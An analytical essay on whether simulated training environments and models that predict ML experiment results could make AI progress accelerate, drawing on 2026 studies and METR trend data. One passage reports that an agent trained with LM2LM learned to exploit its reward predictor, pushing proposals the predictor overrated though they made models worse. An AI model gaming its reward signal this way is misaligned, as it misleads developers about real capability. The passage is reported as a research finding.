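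A shortage of text could produce such a plateau, but the plateau ended in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss has fallen by 0.156 a year since February, compared with 0.022 a year before. The stock of human text did not jump, so OpenAI must have trained bigger models, learned more from the same text or found useful data elsewhere. A text shortage may not have caused the plateau either, since according to gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Human text is finite, but these figures don't show that it is limiting progress now.

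Training experience is easier to produce, but more rollouts do not guarantee more learning. If overfitting caused the sudden drop in Prime Intellect's Forth scores, models also need a continual supply of new tasks to keep learning from practice.

Models also learn little from each attempt in RL. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord contrasts RL with pretraining, which corrects the model at every token. An RL agent may work for hours and receive only a pass or fail grade, which carries at most one bit of information. If a typical attempt grows from 10,000 tokens to a million, the agent must generate a hundred times as much text to get the same feedback.

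As in the comparison with ECHO, though, counting bits understates what RL achieves. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from RL. But in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that large increases in RL had made overall progress somewhat faster without causing any very large jumps (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025).

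### Whether models can supply the missing environments

AI labs have been willing to spend heavily on training environments. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year.

Running an environment can also take more computing than running the agent. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on machine-learning problems, where checking a solution means training a model on real data. RL took 883 GPU-hours with real training runs and 269 when a language model predicted their results, so the real runs accounted for about 70% of the computing. In AWM's simulated shops, by contrast, a reply requires only a database query. Environments are therefore a severe bottleneck for some tasks and a minor one for others.

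Models can generate simple environments cheaply, as AWM did for less than a dollar each. WildAWM's realistic tasks cost more because the system has to confirm that each task is possible and that its verifier is sound.

Judging whether a task is worth setting may be harder to automate. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which, like training environments, need a task and a way to score it. METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Training tasks don't have to meet the same standard, because developers can generate thousands and discard the bad ones, but developers still need a reliable way to identify which ones are bad.

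A learned simulator removes the need to program an environment, but it has to learn from real recordings, and in Word2World and DreamGym that requirement offset much of the saving. It also can't supply facts it never learned, and it uses computing power to imitate things that may be nearly free to run directly. Simulation therefore saves the most where real runs are slow, expensive or dangerous.

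### One-off gains and growth rates

Suppose a laboratory takes 40 weeks to develop a model and spends 10 of them on RL. A simulator that halves the RL stage saves 5 weeks, or 12.5% of the cycle. If only one model benefits, it arrives five weeks early and later models follow at the old pace. If every later cycle also takes 35 weeks, the laboratory completes 14% more cycles per year, which is a one-time increase in pace. Even a simulator that made RL instantaneous would leave a 30-week cycle and raise the pace by at most a third. The same limit applies to savings in training steps, such as those from ECHO.

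The laboratory could instead keep the 10 weeks and give its agents twice as much practice. That kind of gain is also hard to repeat. If RL uses 1% of a training budget, increasing it fiftyfold raises the whole budget by only 49%, but another fiftyfold increase would multiply the new budget by 17. Progress can therefore be fast while a laboratory brings RL up to the scale of pretraining, and slow down afterwards.

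For the curve to keep steepening, each improvement has to lead to the next. In the simplest version of the loop, each generation of models gains some number of points from simulated training, and that gain determines the next one:

next generation's gain = r × this generation's gain

The value of r combines two effects: how much a better model improves the simulator, and how much a better simulator improves the next model. If a 10-point gain in the model makes the simulator 8 points better, and those 8 points make the next model 5 points better, r is 0.5. Starting from a gain of 10 points:

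| Value of r | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 4 | Generation 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 1.2 | 10 | 12 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 1.2, then 0.1 lower each time | 10 | 12 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 11.9 | 60.3 |

When r is 0.5, the loop fades and the total never exceeds 20 points, no matter how many generations follow. When r is 1, the loop adds to progress at a steady rate. Progress accelerates only while r stays above 1. In the last row, which shows diminishing returns, the loop speeds up at first and then weakens as each round of improvement becomes harder.

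No one appears to have measured r for simulated environments. Measuring it would require training an agent in a simulator, turning the improved agent into the next simulator, and repeating this several times. *EnvACE* comes closest, since it trains one model as both agent and simulator, but its gains were small and it relied on a larger model as judge. The indirect evidence is mixed. On GlobeBench, the best predictor was a general frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that better models make better simulators. But Qwen's larger search agent gained much less from simulated practice than its smaller one.

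Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the wider loop of AI improving AI into three links. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than he used to. He is less sure of the second, because extra labour may achieve little if researchers lack the computing power to run their experiments. He thinks acceleration "could go either way", though he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the loop doesn't keep accelerating.

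### Predicting the results of machine-learning experiments

A model that predicts the results of machine-learning experiments could speed up research on every stage of training, including pretraining, whereas a simulated shop or terminal affects only the RL stage. Such a model could also ease the shortage of computing power that worries Davidson. Researchers at Amazon and several universities published three studies of this idea between August and October 2026.

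In the most basic kind of AI research world model, a language model reads a description of a training set-up and a proposed change, then predicts how much the change will help. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 real experiments on pretraining, post-training and inference, which had used 171,862 GPU-hours in total, or about 65 each. The main predictor was Claude Opus 5, without any special training.

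The model's ranking of the proposed changes was scored with a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Across five set-ups, the average correlation was 0.506 when the model relied on general knowledge and 0.774 when its prompt included records of other experiments on the same system. Records from different systems helped less, raising the correlation from 0.628 to 0.729 in another set of tests. When the model chose which 24 experiments an automated researcher should run, the final improvement was 15.8% larger if it started with records from the same system than if it started with no records.

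One experiment compared 13 language models as predictors. The strongest reached a correlation of 0.621 without records, while the weakest reached 0.638 with them. Greatly increasing one model's reasoning effort raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, whereas giving it records raised it to 0.892. The simulator's quality therefore depended more on real data than on the model's ability. This weakens the case for a self-sustaining loop, because a smarter model would still need expensive real experiments.

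### Replacing most real runs during RL

Yang and colleagues used predicted scores as rewards. Their agents compete in data-science contests from the website Kaggle, writing programs that train models on a contest's data. In ordinary GRPO, each program has to run before it gets a score. In their method, WMRL, a language model reads the program and predicts its score, and only about one in ten groups of attempts is also run.

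WMRL uses the real runs to correct the predictions in two ways. It first fits a curve from predicted to real scores. If programs with a predicted score of 0.6 really earn about 0.4, WMRL lowers similar predictions to 0.4. Since individual predictions can still be wrong, WMRL also gives real runs more influence over training:

weight of a real group = 1 + current squared error / squared error after the warm-up

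A predicted group always has a weight of 1. If the squared error doubles after the warm-up, a real group counts three times as much as a predicted one. So training relies more on real results when a contest depends on chance or on details that no one could predict from the code.

The table shows the total computing used and the agents' average percentile on the leaderboards of contests they had not trained on:

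| Source of rewards | 4B agent, GPU-hours | 4B agent, percentile | 9B agent, GPU-hours | 9B agent, percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | – | 7.3 | – | 9.6 |
| Real runs | 883 | 15.2 | 1,174 | 18.8 |
| Predictions only | 269 | 12.9 | 330 | 16.1 |
| WMRL | 286 | 16.4 | 349 | 21.6 |

WMRL slightly beat training on real runs while using less than a third of the computing. It also beat real-run training on a second benchmark, by 3.1 points for the smaller agent and 1.6 for the larger. The saving is more convincing than the improvement, because Yang and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows why corrected predictions should approach the results of real runs but not why they should surpass them, and the paper gives no margins of error for these scores. Mixing real and predicted rewards without the corrections scored only 13.5 and 16.8, so the corrections seem essential.

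The predictor was a copy of the same Qwen model that the agent started from, so these agents, unlike Qwen's smaller agents, can't have learned from a larger simulator. But the predictor stayed fixed, so the experiment covers only one round of the loop. Training the 4B agent took 269 GPU-hours even with no real runs, so predictions could not have cut the compute by more than a factor of 3.3.

*MLE-World* (2026) uses a similar predictor to guide a search for better programs, but doesn't train the agent on the predictor's scores. It predicts everything a machine-learning program would print, including error messages, so the agent can fix some bugs before running anything. The predictor's confidence determines when a real run is necessary.

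### Training a model to propose better experiments

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to invent improvements to other language models. Their method, LM2LM, uses three models. Qwen3.8-27B proposes a change to a model's architecture, training objective or optimisation. GPT-6 Sol reads records of real experiments and predicts how much the change will help. When a proposal needs a real test, GPT-6 Astra writes the code, and the team trains the altered model from scratch.

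To compute the reward, the team divides the predicted gain by a typical gain for that task, so that no single task dominates, and limits the result to between −6 and 6. Proposals unlike the others in their group get a bonus. Proposals that repeat an earlier experiment rank below every valid new one, and proposals that GPT-6 Astra couldn't implement get −6.

GPT-6 Sol starts with 100 real records. Three times during training, the team runs some of the proposals that GPT-6 Sol currently rates highest and adds the results to its prompt, for a total of 200 real runs. The team chooses these proposals because RL is about to reinforce any that GPT-6 Sol overrates.

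Lin and colleagues estimate that ordinary RL would require 25,600 real runs and cost more than $16 million. That figure assumes every run uses a comparatively large model and costs about $640. Their own experiments cost around $200 each, which would put 25,600 runs at about $5 million. LM2LM's real runs and predictions cost $40,100, still less than a hundredth of that.

The team tested the proposals by running them on tasks that had not appeared in training. The table gives the results for ordinary language models, with gains in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how much better the altered model predicts text:

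| Model proposing the change | Average gain | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 real records | 4.04 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 real records | 6.15 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B after LM2LM | 17.06 | 39.2% |

The trained model's average gain was almost three times that of GPT-6 Sol with the records, but it made the better proposals in only 31 of the 60 test situations, so its lead must come from a few large improvements. That may be enough for research, where one good idea can make up for many failures. On a family of models left out of training, its average gain was 53.72, compared with 21.63 for GPT-6 Sol with the records.

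LM2LM's additional real runs kept the agent from exploiting the predictor's mistakes. In a control experiment, the predictor kept its original 100 records throughout. Its accuracy at ordering pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37% by step 128, worse than guessing, because the agent had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. One of these was a change to the optimiser of a small model called NanoChat. The predictor predicted an improvement, but the change made the model worse. By step 64, the change's share of NanoChat proposals had risen from 30% to 79%. With the additional real runs, the share fell to 8%. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controllers also learned to exploit the mistakes of a learned model.

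LM2LM offers some evidence for a feedback loop, because a 27-billion-parameter model became better at proposing experiments than the model that supplied its rewards. But it depended on two frontier models throughout. It also improved only small language models, and changes that help a small model may not help a large one. Davidson raises a related concern, that some useful algorithms might appear only at a larger scale of training. Lin and colleagues also tested single proposals rather than complete research projects. The three Amazon studies share some authors, so an independent group would need to repeat the results, preferably on models closer in size to those that laboratories release.

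### What has sped up, and possible causes

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that this horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold per year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months. METR has since changed the tasks, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

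The trend seems robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, and one plausible kind of error would make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

Broader measures have also accelerated. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the best score on its capabilities index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, around the time laboratories began to focus on reasoning models and RL. In a separate analysis, it found a speed-up in three of four measures. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. One would expect this pattern if RL with good verifiers had caused much of the acceleration, but it doesn't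 show how much came from simulated environments rather than real ones or plain mathematics problems.

METR also examined progress inside Anthropic and concluded that capabilities have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR thinks AI systems doing research probably account for most of the speedup.

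Under another explanation, the acceleration looks more like a one-off gain. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that each company then improved at a steady rate. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's change, so nostalgebraist suggests that both companies benefited from large-scale RL, which Anthropic started later. In the recurrence above, that would resemble an r of about 1, where the pace rises once and then stays constant.

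The sudden drop in OpenAI's pretraining loss needs a different explanation. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the later RL stage. Training in simulated environments could therefore have lowered it only indirectly, for example by producing agents that helped researchers improve pretraining. gw thinks ordinary causes are enough to explain the drop: OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and used computing power that had become available in the meantime. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

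It is also unclear how much the lower loss has improved finished models. Two capability indices show no matching break in their trends, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models benefit from writing longer answers.

None of these explanations attributes a share of the progress to world models or simulated environments. Simulated practice is one part of RL, so its direct contribution can't exceed that of RL as a whole. That limit leaves a wide range, which outsiders can't narrow much because laboratories reveal little about their training. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic gave METR internal data on RL and on how the company divides its computing power, then redacted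 most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up its competitors. Meta and Alibaba have described their world models in detail, but these are research models and don't show how much simulated practice the companies use to train their main products.

To slow AI development, Pachocki has suggested that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss and cross each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. According to Lorica, Anthropic has warned that such limits would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Cheap simulated environments would make that easier, and the limits would not cover the resulting gains because they apply only to pretraining loss.
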